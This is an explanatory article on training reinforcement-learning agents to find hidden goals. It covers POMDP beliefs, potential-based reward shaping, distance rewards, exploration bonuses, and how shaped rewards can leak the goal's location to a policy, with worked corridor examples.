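# Training agents to find hidden goals: modified rewards, withheld goal location and transfer

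## The problem of training an agent to find a goal it cannot see

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Many of the tasks researchers set for agents consist of reaching something, such as the exit of a maze, a cube on a table, or a particular object in a house. In use, the agent often has no information about where its target is. During training, the developer usually knows the location and can help by showing it to the agent or by rewarding the agent for getting closer. But an agent that does very well with this help may do badly once it is removed.

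### Policies, rewards and a corridor

A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Training changes the policy, and the finished policy is what the developer deploys. The reward is the number that arrives after each step. The return is the total reward over an episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1:

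return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, interpret this sum as the expected total reward if the run had a 1 − γ chance of stopping at every step. A low γ therefore favours rewards that come soon.

A corridor of seven cells, numbered −2 to +4, illustrates the problem. The agent starts at cell 0, and the goal is at −2 or +4 with equal probability. Each step moves the agent one cell left or right and gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at the goal. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps, so a better policy reaches the goal in fewer steps on average.

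An agent that can see the goal walks straight to it. A blind agent observes only its own cell, so it has to try one end and, if the episode does not stop there, cross all six cells to the other end.

| Policy | Steps if the goal is at −2 | Steps if the goal is at +4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in view, walk to it | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Goal hidden, near end first | 2 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 5 |
| Goal hidden, far end first | 4 + 6 = 10 | 4 | 7 |

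An agent that cannot see the goal must be ready to visit both ends to be sure of finding it, and detours only add steps, so the best it can average is 5 steps. Seeing the goal before setting out would reduce the average to 3, so a look would be worth taking if it took no more than two steps. Starting with the near end is better than starting with the far end, which averages 7 steps, but this ranking depends on the fair coin. If the goal were at +4 nearly every time, starting with the far end would be quicker on average.

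### Acting on a history

The goal's location in the corridor is a hidden variable, a part of the environment's state that the policy does not observe. This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP by its states, its actions, the probability T of each next state, a reward function, the possible observations, and the probability O of each observation given the last action and the state it led to. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the corridor, a state consists of the agent's cell and the goal's cell, and the blind agent observes only its own cell.

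A rule that depends only on the current observation cannot handle this well. At cell −1, the agent should move left on its way to the near end and right on its way back after finding nothing, but the observation is the same both times. A fixed rule from cells to actions must pick one direction, and the best such rule finds the goal in half the episodes and gets stuck in the rest. Kaelbling and colleagues note that adding randomness helps somewhat, since the agent can then escape its loops. In the corridor, an agent that moves left or right with equal probability at every interior cell, and turns back at each dead end, always reaches the goal, but it takes 26 steps on average, compared with 5 for an agent that remembers whether it has already been to the near end.

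So a policy for a POMDP takes in a history. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, define it as a function from all the observations and actions so far to a probability for each possible next action. Histories get longer with every step, but the agent does not have to store them whole. It is enough to keep the belief, the probability of each state given the history, a result that *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) takes as its starting point. After action a and observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

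b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the chance of having moved into s′, the factor O weights that chance by how well s′ fits the observation, and the denominator makes the beliefs add up to 1. The calculation is trivial for the seven-cell corridor. The belief about the goal starts at one half for each end and stays there until the agent reaches an end. The agent then knows where the goal is, whether or not it is at that end.

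Beliefs are often messier. The example in Kaelbling and colleagues is also a corridor, with four cells and a goal fixed in the third, but the hidden variable is the agent's own position. Each move has a one-in-ten chance of going the wrong way. An agent that starts with equal belief in the three other cells, moves east and does not observe the goal should hold beliefs of 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450 in cells 1, 2 and 4. If it moves east again and still does not observe the goal, these become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent cannot be certain of its position until it observes the goal.

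This framework does not separate actions that gather information from actions that complete the task. A step to the left in the seven-cell corridor brings the agent closer to one possible goal and also helps test whether the goal is there. In robotics, information gathering can be more explicit. *LEAP* (2026) studies four-legged robots navigating hazardous terrain, where the agent observes the goal only when its sensor points toward it, so the policy must also learn to aim the sensor.

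### What the policy sees, what training pays for, and what counts

The observation, the training reward and the evaluation reward are easy to confuse. The observation is the policy's input. The training reward is the number that the learning algorithm tries to increase by updating the policy. The policy doesn't receive this reward unless the developer adds it as an input. The evaluation reward is the measure the developer uses to judge the finished policy. Simple accounts of reinforcement learning use the same reward for training and evaluation, but a developer can use different ones.

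In *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025), for instance, a driving simulator supplies two rewards. The sparse reward, which is informative only at or near success, reflects whether the car completed its route without collisions or major infractions. The simulator also computes a dense reward, informative at most steps, from its internal state. Only the sparse reward is meaningful at deployment, and the paper warns that the dense one "may be misaligned with the true objective". The true objective can be even harder to turn into a training reward. In one evaluation in *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026), a study of agents that search for objects, an agent succeeds if it stops with the correct object in view and within one metre of the camera, and a person checks that the object is the correct one. A person can judge a finished system this way, but it would be impractical for producing a reward at every step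 of training.

Developers change the training reward mostly because sparse rewards are hard to learn from. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the plainest reward for a goal, 1 if the state accomplishes it and 0 if not, as very inefficient, because the agent gets no feedback until it arrives. In a large maze an untrained agent may wander through episode after episode without arriving, and to the learning algorithm all of those failures look the same. The survey's alternative is to pay according to distance:

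R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g))

Here φ and ψ map the state s and the goal g into a common space where d measures the distance between them. If the corridor's goal is at +4, a step from 0 to 1 raises this reward from −4 to −3, so the algorithm gets useful feedback after a single move. Changing the reward can also change which policy is best. One method, potential-based shaping, avoids this by adding to the reward the discounted change in a score given to each state.

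The observation is changed because the simulator already holds the goal's location, which it needs to detect success. Cai and colleagues call information privileged if it is available in training but not afterwards, such as the full state of a simulator or the readings of a more precise sensor. They allow policies to use the state during training, but the target remains the best policy that acts on its history alone, because the state is unavailable at test time. The agents in *F2A-ObjectNav* work under the same restriction. Each receives the name or description of an object and has to find it in an unfamiliar environment from partial observations.

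### Two places to remove the location from

Information about the goal's location can enter training through the observation or the reward, and a developer can remove it from one while leaving it in the other. If the policy for the corridor receives the goal's cell as an input and the reward is still −1 per step, the reward doesn't indicate direction, but the policy can learn to walk straight to the goal because its input includes the location. If the developer instead hides the goal's cell and rewards the agent for getting closer, the algorithm has a graded signal at every step, but the policy must choose its moves without the location. At cell 0 the signal even cancels out across episodes, because a step left moves the agent closer to the goal in half of them and farther away in the other half, and the policy's input doesn't distinguish the two cases.

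The reward must still depend on the goal's location in one way, because without a reward for arriving there, the agent would have no goal to learn about. But the developer can remove the graded part of the reward, which gives the agent information about the location before it arrives.

MiniHack, a toolkit for building small tasks inside the dungeon game NetHack, includes navigation tasks called MazeWalk that come in two versions, which differ in what the agent observes. *MiniHack the Planet* (2021), the paper that introduced the toolkit, describes procedurally generated mazes on grids of 9×9, 15×15 and 45×19 cells. The agent sees the layout of the maze and the location of the goal in the mapped version, but has to explore to find them in the ordinary version. According to the MazeWalk documentation, the reward for reaching the goal is +1 in both versions.

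The mapped version reveals the passages as well as the goal, so comparing the pair would not separate the effect of not knowing the route from that of not knowing the destination. In the seven-cell corridor, only the destination is unknown, because there is no layout to discover. Without discounting, the +1 reward is worth the same after a quick search as after a slow one, provided the agent arrives before time runs out. *MiniHack the Planet* used γ = 0.999 in its experiments, which slightly favors arriving early. The experiments also subtracted 0.001 whenever an action failed to advance the game's clock, as when the agent walks into a wall, so the developers had altered the default reward for training even in these simple tasks.

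Those experiments suggest that hiding information from agents hurts their performance, but they don't show how much of the damage comes from the hidden goal, because they combine several difficulties. The baseline agents, which used a recurrent network as memory, often solved the simpler navigation tasks quickly. They stopped making progress as the researchers enlarged the mazes, restricted what the agents could observe, and added monsters and traps. The results are also limited to agents from 2021.

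MiniHack also lets developers write a custom reward function, which receives the environment itself along with the agent's action and observations. Such a function could measure the distance to the goal and reward the agent for reducing it, without changing what the policy sees of the maze. *MiniHack the Planet* recommends that researchers disclose any additional information used in training or testing when they compare results. For hidden goals, it would also help to disclose whether the policy received that information or whether it was used only to compute the reward.

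### Why seeing the goal does not teach searching

The best policy for a hidden goal is to search, and the policy must cover what to do after looking in the wrong place. A policy trained with the goal in view can take a direct route, so it does not need to learn this. In the corridor, once such a policy has mastered its task, it enters an end cell only when the goal is there, so training gives it no practice in turning round at an empty end. If the goal is then removed from its input, there is little reason to expect it to do better than walk to one end and stay there. If the goal had also been at the same end in every training episode, the policy might simply have learned to go to that end. This would be an instance of goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions.

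Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, make the same point with an example of three doors, one of which is the target for several episodes in a row. An expert that sees the target goes straight to it and never explores. A student that cannot see the target is trained only to copy the expert's actions. Because the opening observation is the same whichever door is correct, the student learns to choose a door at random in every episode, regardless of what it found in earlier ones. It needs three attempts on average to find the target, compared with two for a policy that rules out the doors it has already tried.

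A much more general system showed a related weakness. Poddar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, write short programs that controlled a simulated robot, with the task of picking up a peg and inserting it into a hole. Under full observability, it succeeded about 65% of the time. With only a camera on the robot's wrist, it had to look for the peg and succeeded about 50% of the time, while a policy that the researchers had trained to search succeeded about 78% of the time. This is only one task, and a wrist camera makes the peg harder to handle as well as to find, so the 15-point drop does not measure poor searching alone.

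The obvious method is to hide the goal from the start of training, reward the agent only for reaching it, and let the agent work out how to search. This would succeed quickly in the corridor. In larger problems, as Poddar and colleagues point out, it often takes an impractical amount of experience, because the agent has to learn to gather information while also learning to use it, from a reward it seldom receives.

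## Choosing a training reward that keeps the right search behaviour

The simplest way to help an agent that seldom reaches a hidden goal is to reward it for getting closer. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) did this in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a target. In their account of the first experiments, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it was rewarded on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the rest.

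Hiding the goal does not prevent this. Suppose the developer of the seven-cell corridor adds +3 for every step that brings the agent closer to the goal, on top of the usual −1 per step. An agent that shuttles between cells 0 and 1 gains 2 on one step and loses 1 on the other, whichever end the goal is at. It nets +1 per round trip without learning where the goal is, and reaching the goal would stop it from collecting more reward.

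### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to reward progress without this side effect. The developer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a higher potential earns roughly the difference, and moving back forfeits it. The theorem is that a policy is optimal for the shaped reward R + F exactly when it is optimal for the original reward R. To see why, add up the discounted shaping over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

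[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₁) appears as +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket and as −γΦ(s₁) in the second, so it cancels, as does every other potential between the first and the last. If the final state has a potential of 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. In a task that never ends, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to 0 as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Either way, shaping adds the same constant to the return of every policy that starts from s₀. Klassen points out that because this holds for every policy, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

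In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so it is 0 at the goal. A step towards the goal now gives a reward of −1 + 1 = 0, and a step away gives −1 − 1 = −2. The shuttling agent loses 2 per round trip, the same as without shaping.

The theorem also establishes the converse, that apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other kind of bonus for moving between states preserves the best policies in every possible environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that a different bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the developer then needs an argument specific to that environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

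### A potential that uses the hidden location

The original theorem concerns policies that see the state. The version for hidden goals that follows is derived here from the same sum. Let a state consist of the agent's own situation x and the goal's location g, and let the potential Φ(x, g) depend on both. The potentials cancel however the agent chose its actions, so they also cancel for a policy that acts on its history and never observes g. Write J(π | g) for the average return of policy π when the goal is at g, and J′ for the same quantity with shaping. If every episode starts from x₀, then for each location

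J′(π | g) = J(π | g) − Φ(x₀, g)

If the goal is at g with probability p(g), averaging over locations gives

J′(π) = J(π) − Σ_g p(g) Φ(x₀, g)

The last term depends on the goal's location but not on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's average return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. This holds even though the potential uses a location that no policy is given.

In the corridor with a fair coin, shaping adds 2 to the return when the goal is at −2 and 4 when it is at +4, so it adds 3 on average. The average return rises from −5 to −2 for searching the near end first, and from −7 to −4 for searching the far end first. The potential is minus the number of steps an agent that can see the goal would need, so the shaped return is minus the number of extra steps the blind agent takes because it doesn't know where the goal is.

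All this holds only if the policy does not receive the shaped reward as an input. In the corridor, the first shaped reward is 0 or −2 depending on which side the goal is on, so it would reveal the goal's location after one step. The ranking argument applies only to a fixed set of policies. Adding the reward to the input enlarges that set, and the best policy in the larger set may depend on a signal that will be missing at deployment.

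The closest results in Bahrpeyma's review use potentials built from what the agent could know. Eck and colleagues (2016) included the agent's belief in the potential for planning in POMDPs. Lidayan and colleagues (2025) defined potentials over the whole interaction history. For agents trained across many tasks, they proved that the best learning strategy under shaping remains the best without it if and only if the shaping takes this form. A potential that uses the goal's true location goes further by using information that the agent's history does not contain. Bahrpeyma cautions that the theorem for changing potentials does not by itself cover information that was unavailable at the time of the step. That caution doesn't apply to the corridor, because the simulator fixes the goal's location before the first step.

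### What the agent can learn from it

Preserving the ranking is one thing, and helping the agent search is another. A policy that cannot see the goal can only respond to the shaping averaged over the places where the goal might still be. On average, then, the shaping acts like a potential on histories:

Φ̄(h) = Σ_g Pr(g | h) Φ(x, g)

With a fair coin, this averaged potential is −3 in every cell of the corridor until the agent reaches an end. At cell −1, for instance, the goal is either 1 or 5 steps away. The shaping therefore doesn't favour either end for the first try. Once the agent has found the near end empty, the averaged potential is −6 and rises by 1 with every step to the right. After that, carrying on gives a reward of 0 and turning back gives −2, so the shaping teaches the agent to cross to the other end after a failed search.

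A potential based on the agent's belief can also help with the first move. Suppose the potential is minus the average number of steps that the best blind search still needs, which is 5 at the start, 4 after a step left and 6 after a step right. The first step left then gives a reward of 0 and the first step right gives −2. The agent could work out this potential from its own history, so rewards computed from it would not reveal the goal's location. However, the developer needs to know how valuable each stage of the search is, and knowing that exactly amounts to having solved the problem. For ordinary tasks, Klassen concludes that a good potential is a rough estimate of each state's value under the best policy. For hidden goals, this suggests estimating the value of a search in progress, which the distance to the goal does not measure.

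### Time limits and changing potentials

The cancellation leaves one term at the end of the episode, and a carelessly handled time limit can add that term back to the return. Suppose the goal is at the near end in 36% of episodes and every episode stops after at most seven moves. Searching the far end first is then the better plan, because it finds the goal in 64% of episodes rather than 36%, and its average return without shaping is −5.08 rather than −5.20.

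If the developer leaves the potential at minus the distance when time runs out, the shaped returns are −2.88 for the far end first and −2.56 for the near end first, so the worse plan scores higher. The agent that starts with the near end and misses is one cell short of the far goal when the episode stops, and it keeps the reward for having got that close. Setting the potential of the last state to 0 removes that reward, and the returns become −1.80 and −1.92, which puts the plans back in the right order. Müller and Kudenko (2025) state explicitly in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential has to be 0 in every state where an episode ends, even if it ends only because training cuts it off.

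The potential may also change during training, for example because the developer is learning it from data. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the sum still cancels if each step uses the potential in force on departure and the one in force on arrival:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here k counts the steps. The total is then −Φ₀(s₀), again the same for every policy, if the potential stays at 0 in final states. Bahrpeyma describes how this can go wrong in the many algorithms that store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If a program keeps the old potential for a stored step's departure state but recomputes the potential of its arrival state with a newer function, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the newest function restores the fixed-potential form, but the reward then changes slightly after each update.

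Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, take this second route. A small vision-language model, which takes images and text, judges which of two training images is closer to the described goal. A second model learns a potential from these judgements, and the program recomputes the shaping reward for all stored steps whenever the potential changes. They argue that wrong judgements reduce the gain in learning speed but do not change which policy is best, so a small, less accurate model is good enough. Using the judgements directly as the reward would let those mistakes change the task itself. Bahrpeyma is more cautious about changing potentials, because the theorem describes the decision problem and doesn't establish that a neural network will learn well from a reward that keeps changing.

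### Using the distance as the reward itself

A developer can also use the same distance without taking differences, by setting the reward after each move to minus the distance to the goal. This is the distance reward from the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Although it resembles the potential above, its distance terms don't cancel when the rewards are added up, and it penalises a step far from the goal more than a step near it.

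Suppose again that the goal is at the near end with probability 0.36, this time with no time limit. Starting with the near end takes 0.36 × 2 + 0.64 × 8 = 5.84 steps on average, and starting with the far end takes 0.36 × 10 + 0.64 × 4 = 6.16, so the near end should come first. Now add up the distances. An agent that starts with the near end pays 1 if the goal is there and 26 if it is not. An agent that starts with the far end pays 6 if the goal is there and 33 if it is not. The averages are

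- near end first: −(0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 26) = −17.00
- far end first: −(0.36 × 33 + 0.64 × 6) = −15.72

so this reward teaches the wrong search order. When the goal is at the near end, going there first saves 8 steps, and when it is at the far end, going there first saves 4. In the currency of the distance reward those savings are 32 and 20. The near end's advantage has shrunk from 2 to 1 to 1.6 to 1, which is no longer enough to make up for its lower probability.

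The mistake is small, adding 0.32 steps per episode, and it occurs only when the probability of the near end is between about 0.333 and 0.385. With a fair coin, the distance reward gets the order right. But the mistake would not show in the training curve, because the reward rises as the agent switches to the slower search.

### Exploration bonuses and fading

An exploration bonus is a reward for novelty, such as entering a place the agent has not visited or seeing something it failed to predict. The bonus is calculated without the goal's location, so it can't reveal where the goal is. A fading schedule starts with a helpful reward and reduces its weight during training. The table gives scores for both search orders in the corridor under these and the earlier rewards. The goal is at the near end in 36% of episodes, and there is no time limit.

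| Training reward | Near end first | Far end first | Scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step | −5.84 | −6.16 | Near |
| −1 per step, plus shaping from the distance potential | −2.56 | −2.88 | Near |
| Minus the distance after each move | −17.00 | −15.72 | Far |
| −1 per step, plus 3 for each new cell in the episode | 7.84 | 8.00 | Far |
| −1 per step, minus 0.5 × distance | −14.34 | −14.02 | Far |
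| −1 per step, minus 0.1 × distance | −7.54 | −7.73 | Near |

The bonus for new cells favours searching the far end first because the agent then sees slightly more of the corridor before it finds the goal. In effect, the bonus rewards a longer search. With a bonus of less than 2 per new cell, the right order would still score higher, but a developer working on a large maze would not know the corresponding limit.

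Researchers have tried to remove the bias from such bonuses while keeping their benefit. Bahrpeyma describes a correction by Forbes and colleagues (2024) that subtracts every bonus, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends. The agent still gets each bonus at the moment of discovery, but the bonuses total 0 over the episode. In small grid worlds with sparse rewards, the uncorrected bonuses led agents to worse policies. A later method from the same group (2025) adjusts the bonus using the agent's own estimates of how good each action is. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, this method kept the benefit of the bonus, while the earlier corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and the agent's estimates can be poor early in training.

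With fading, the reward only has to be right by the end of training. The last two rows of the table are two points on such a schedule. The distance reward favours the far end while its weight is above 0.25 and the near end once it falls below that. An agent that has spent most of its training on the wrong order then has to unlearn it, perhaps when it has almost stopped trying new actions. A schedule that stopped at 0.3 would leave the wrong order in place. Bahrpeyma lists methods with proofs that the policy approaches the unshaped solution as the extra reward vanishes, but such proofs cover only the limit, not the policy after a fixed amount of training. A potential gives the right ranking at every weight, so it doesn't need fading to correct the order. If a developer wants to fade one anyway, the original theorem still applies to each episode as long as the weight changes only between episodes.

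### Equal optima, unequal speed

Potential-based shaping can slow learning even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Wiewiora explains part of the reason in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For learners that store Q-values (estimates of the return from taking a given action in a given state) in a table, potential-based shaping leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the initial Q-values. A poorly chosen potential can therefore slow learning by making those initial estimates misleading.

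Müller and Kudenko tested this on a grid of 25 × 25 cells, where the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one. They used the best possible potential, the true value of each state, so every optimal action gave a reward of exactly 0 and every other action gave less. With initial Q-values of −1 or 1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took much longer to become stable, and starting at 0.01 fixed that. If the initial values are too low, almost any action the agent tries turns out better than its initial value, so the agent may keep repeating a poor one. If they are too high, every action turns out worse than its initial value, and the agent has to try them all, possibly several times.

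Müller and Kudenko analyse the first update. If all estimates start at Q₀, an action's estimate rises only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. A developer can add a constant to the potential to meet this condition without changing the initial estimates. The constant shifts the reward of every step that doesn't end the episode, but final states keep their potential of 0, so the shift can make ending the episode look much better or much worse than it is. Müller and Kudenko therefore consider the method less useful when episodes are short or when it matters which final state the agent reaches. The final state matters in a search for a goal whenever a time limit can also end the episode.

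Discounting causes a related problem for distance potentials. With γ = 0.9, an agent 12 steps from the goal that moves one step farther away receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−13) + 12 = +0.3. Moving one step closer gives a larger reward, +2.1, but an agent whose estimates start at 0 is still encouraged to move away. The effect is largest far from the goal, where a searching agent spends much of its time.

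Wiewiora's equivalence assumes that the learner's table has an entry for everything the potential depends on. When the goal is hidden, a table of histories has no entry for the goal's location, so a potential that uses the location cannot be written into the table as initial values. The learner gets the averaged potential Φ̄ plus noise from not knowing where the goal is, and needs more episodes to average out that noise.

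### Dense or sparse

The case for dense rewards gets stronger as the search gets longer. If every distance in the corridor were ten times longer, the best blind search would take 50 steps instead of 5, but random movement would take 2,600 instead of 26. With a limit of a few hundred steps per episode, most early episodes would fail. Some theory also supports dense rewards. Bahrpeyma cites Laud and DeJong (2003), who analysed shaping as a way to reduce the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward, and Gupta and colleagues (2022), who proved that certain shaped rewards reduce the experience an agent needs.

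Experiments are less favourable to the simplest dense rewards. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa et al., 2017) reports a robot task with a key in which training on a distance reward led to a local optimum, meaning behaviour that leaves the task unfinished but that small changes cannot improve. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan et al., 2024) compares dense rewards with a plain reward of −1 per step until the goal, as in the corridor. The plain reward produced better policies, some of which scored higher on the dense reward than policies trained on that dense reward. The paper also reports that how often the untrained policy hits the goal is a good early sign of whether the plain reward will work, and this is easy to measure before anyone designs a shaping reward.

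In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) studied tasks closer to a search. In four of their five tasks, the agent moved around a grid, saw only the 5 × 5 cells around it, and had to find and combine objects or catch animals. It trained in one continuous episode without resets. The agent earned a reward of 100 for completing a task. One version of the training reward also subtracted 0.01 times the distance to the next subgoal at every step, and calculating this distance required object positions that the agent often could not see. They tested all agents on the original tasks, with 100 test environments and 10 training runs for each setting.

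Agents did better on every task when Co-Reyes and colleagues left out the distance reward and instead made the training environment easier, for example by placing food nearby at first. The difference was clearest in the more complex tasks, where the researchers found it harder to design a shaped reward without bias. Agents trained with a standard exploration bonus also struggled in a task that involved collecting materials from moving workers. These results count against raw distance rewards, but the comparison did not include potential-based shaping. The agents also had no memory beyond the objects they carried, so they could not have learned to track where they had already looked.

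The corridor suggests why neither a distance potential nor a bonus for new cells is enough alone when the goal is hidden. In the longer version with a fair coin, the averaged distance potential is the same in every cell until the agent reaches an end, so it doesn't help an untrained agent get there for the first time. The bonus does, because it rewards moving outward wherever the goal is. Once the agent has found one end empty, the potential rewards every step towards the other end, while the bonus gives nothing until the agent has recrossed the cells it already knows. A developer could combine the two, using a corrected or fading bonus to get the agent to the places worth checking and a potential to help it learn what to do after a failed check. If the untrained agent already finds the goal fairly often, a reward of −1 per step is safer, since it requires neither the goal's location nor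 any correction.

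## Keeping the reward from telling the policy where the goal is

Shaping preserves the ranking of search policies only if the policy does not receive the shaped reward as an input, but many agents built for hidden goals receive their rewards. A recurrent policy, which carries memory from one step to the next, often takes in the last action and reward along with the new observation. RL², an algorithm by Duan and colleagues (2016), works this way. *MELD* (Zhao, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2020) describes the RL² policy as a recurrent network that maps observations, actions and rewards directly to actions.

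There is a good reason for the design. RL² is a method for meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can work out a new one from experience. If the tasks differ only in where the goal is, and the observation leaves the goal out, then the reward is what distinguishes one task from another. Zhao and colleagues write the agent's summary of the task as

cₜ = f(x₁…xₜ, r₁…rₜ, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

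where x stands for observations, r for rewards and a for actions, and the policy acts on cₜ together with the current observation. An agent that has found the goal once, and starts again with the goal in the same place, can use that reward to go straight back.

When the developer replaces a sparse reward with a distance reward to speed up training, every r in the formula depends on the goal's location, which the developer had deliberately removed from x.

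### How much a distance reward reveals

Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, trained policies whose only input is the history of rewards and actions. They propose this for transferring a policy between environments that look different, such as a flat car-racing game and a 3D version of it. Their results also show how much a reward can reveal about location.

In their simplest task, Pointmass, the agent moves a point to a target, and the reward depends on the point's distance from the target. The table shows the policies' reward as a percentage of the optimum, for spaces of one to six dimensions.

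| What the policy sees | 1D | 2D | 3D | 4D | 5D | 6D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Only rewards and actions | 98.7 | 97.1 | 95.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 | 57.2 |

A robot searching a floor moves in two dimensions, where the reward alone was worth almost as much as seeing the position.

Byrd and colleagues compare the underlying calculation to trilateration, which finds a position from several distances. Suppose the reward is minus the distance and the target is 3 units east and 4 units north of the agent. The first reward, −5, puts the target somewhere on a circle of radius 5. The agent moves one unit east and the distance falls to √20, about 4.47. The difference between the squared distances gives the target's eastward offset from the starting point:

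x = (25 − 20 + 1) / 2 = 3

The target must then be 4 units north or 4 units south. A move of one unit north brings the distance down to √13, about 3.61, which settles the question:

y = (20 − 13 + 1) / 2 = 4

So the agent can locate the target after two moves, the minimum that Byrd and colleagues give for two dimensions. They point out that a similar calculation works in any number of dimensions, but they do not show that their networks learned to perform it.

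More dimensions require more probing moves. Byrd and colleagues prove that the loss from acting on rewards alone is at most Lε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in reconstructing the state from the history and L limits how steeply value can change between states. They expect, but do not prove, that ε grows exponentially with the number of dimensions if the history has a fixed length, as it did in the Pointmass comparison. The drop from 86% to 57% between five and six dimensions is consistent with this expectation.

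In more complex tasks, the policies reached 66% of the performance of policies that saw the state when balancing a pole on a cart, and 70% in car racing. The racing agent occasionally left the centre of the track to get a more informative reward, then corrected its course. This detour is useless if the reward won't be available at deployment. The researchers also trained these policies to imitate an expert that saw the state. This improved performance only slightly in Pointmass and the pole task, which suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning will learn to use most of the information in a reward without an expert to imitate.

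The method requires a dense reward. A reward given only at the goal leaves the agent without useful feedback for most of its route, and Byrd and colleagues consider learning from it alone infeasible in practice. A distance reward helps training by giving feedback along the route, but when the goal is hidden, that feedback also reveals information about the goal's location if the policy receives the reward as an input.

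None of this is a leak if the reward will still be available at deployment. For example, a radio beacon whose signal gets stronger as the robot approaches is a sensor. Byrd and colleagues assume that a deployed robot could locate itself relative to its waypoints and compute the reward from that. In the pole task, they also tried estimating the reward from camera images, using 100,000 samples. The policy scored 736 with the estimated reward and 836 with the true one. A state-based policy given full-state estimates made from the same amount of data scored 189, about the same as random actions. But an agent looking for a hidden goal can't estimate its distance from the goal this way until it observes something that depends on the goal's location.

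### The corridor with a leak

Suppose the policy for the seven-cell corridor observes the change in distance after each move, +1 for a step closer to the goal and −1 for a step away. The first step then reveals which end the goal is at. If the agent steps left first, it needs 2 steps when the goal is at −2 and 1 + 5 = 6 when it is at +4. If it steps right first, it needs 4 steps wherever the goal is. Both plans average 4 steps, compared with 5 for the best blind search and 3 for an agent that can see the goal.

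To achieve this, the policy only has to keep going after a positive reward and otherwise turn round. It doesn't need to remember which end it has visited, because it never reaches an empty end.

At deployment, nobody can supply the distance to the goal. If the observed reward is instead 0 until the agent arrives, the agent steps from cell 0 to −1, observes 0, turns round, steps back to cell 0, observes 0 and turns round again. It never reaches the goal, even when the goal is two cells from where it started, so it would do better by moving at random.

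How the policy fails depends on how it treats a value that never appeared in training. A second rule, "keep going unless the reward is negative", gives the same behaviour as the first in every training episode. With zeros as input, the second rule takes the agent to one end and leaves it there, so it finds the goal half the time. Both rules get the same training scores, so the scores don't indicate which one the network has learned. Using the full shaped reward as the input has the same problem, because its values in training are 0 and −2, while the plain reward at deployment is always −1, halfway between them.

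### A training score that is too good

The average number of steps in training can also reveal the leak before deployment. In the corridor, no policy can average fewer than 5 steps without information about the goal's location, so a true training average of 4 proves that the policy is getting such information.

The developer has to allow for chance. A blind search that starts with the near end takes either 2 or 8 steps, so its average over n episodes has a standard error of 3/√n. With 100 episodes that is 0.3, so an observed average of 4 would be more than three standard errors below the expected 5. The developer also has to use the same reward for both policies. With the distance potential from the previous section, the best blind search averages a shaped return of −2, and the leaky policy gets −1.

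In a larger environment, the best blind score may be hard to calculate, but the developer can often calculate the best a blind agent could do on one part of the search. If the goal is equally likely to be in any of n places, a blind agent will check the right place first in at most 1/n of episodes. If there are ten rooms and an agent checks the right one first in 60% of episodes, it is not searching blind. In meta-reinforcement learning, this test applies only to the first episode of a new task, because in later episodes the agent can legitimately use what it found earlier.

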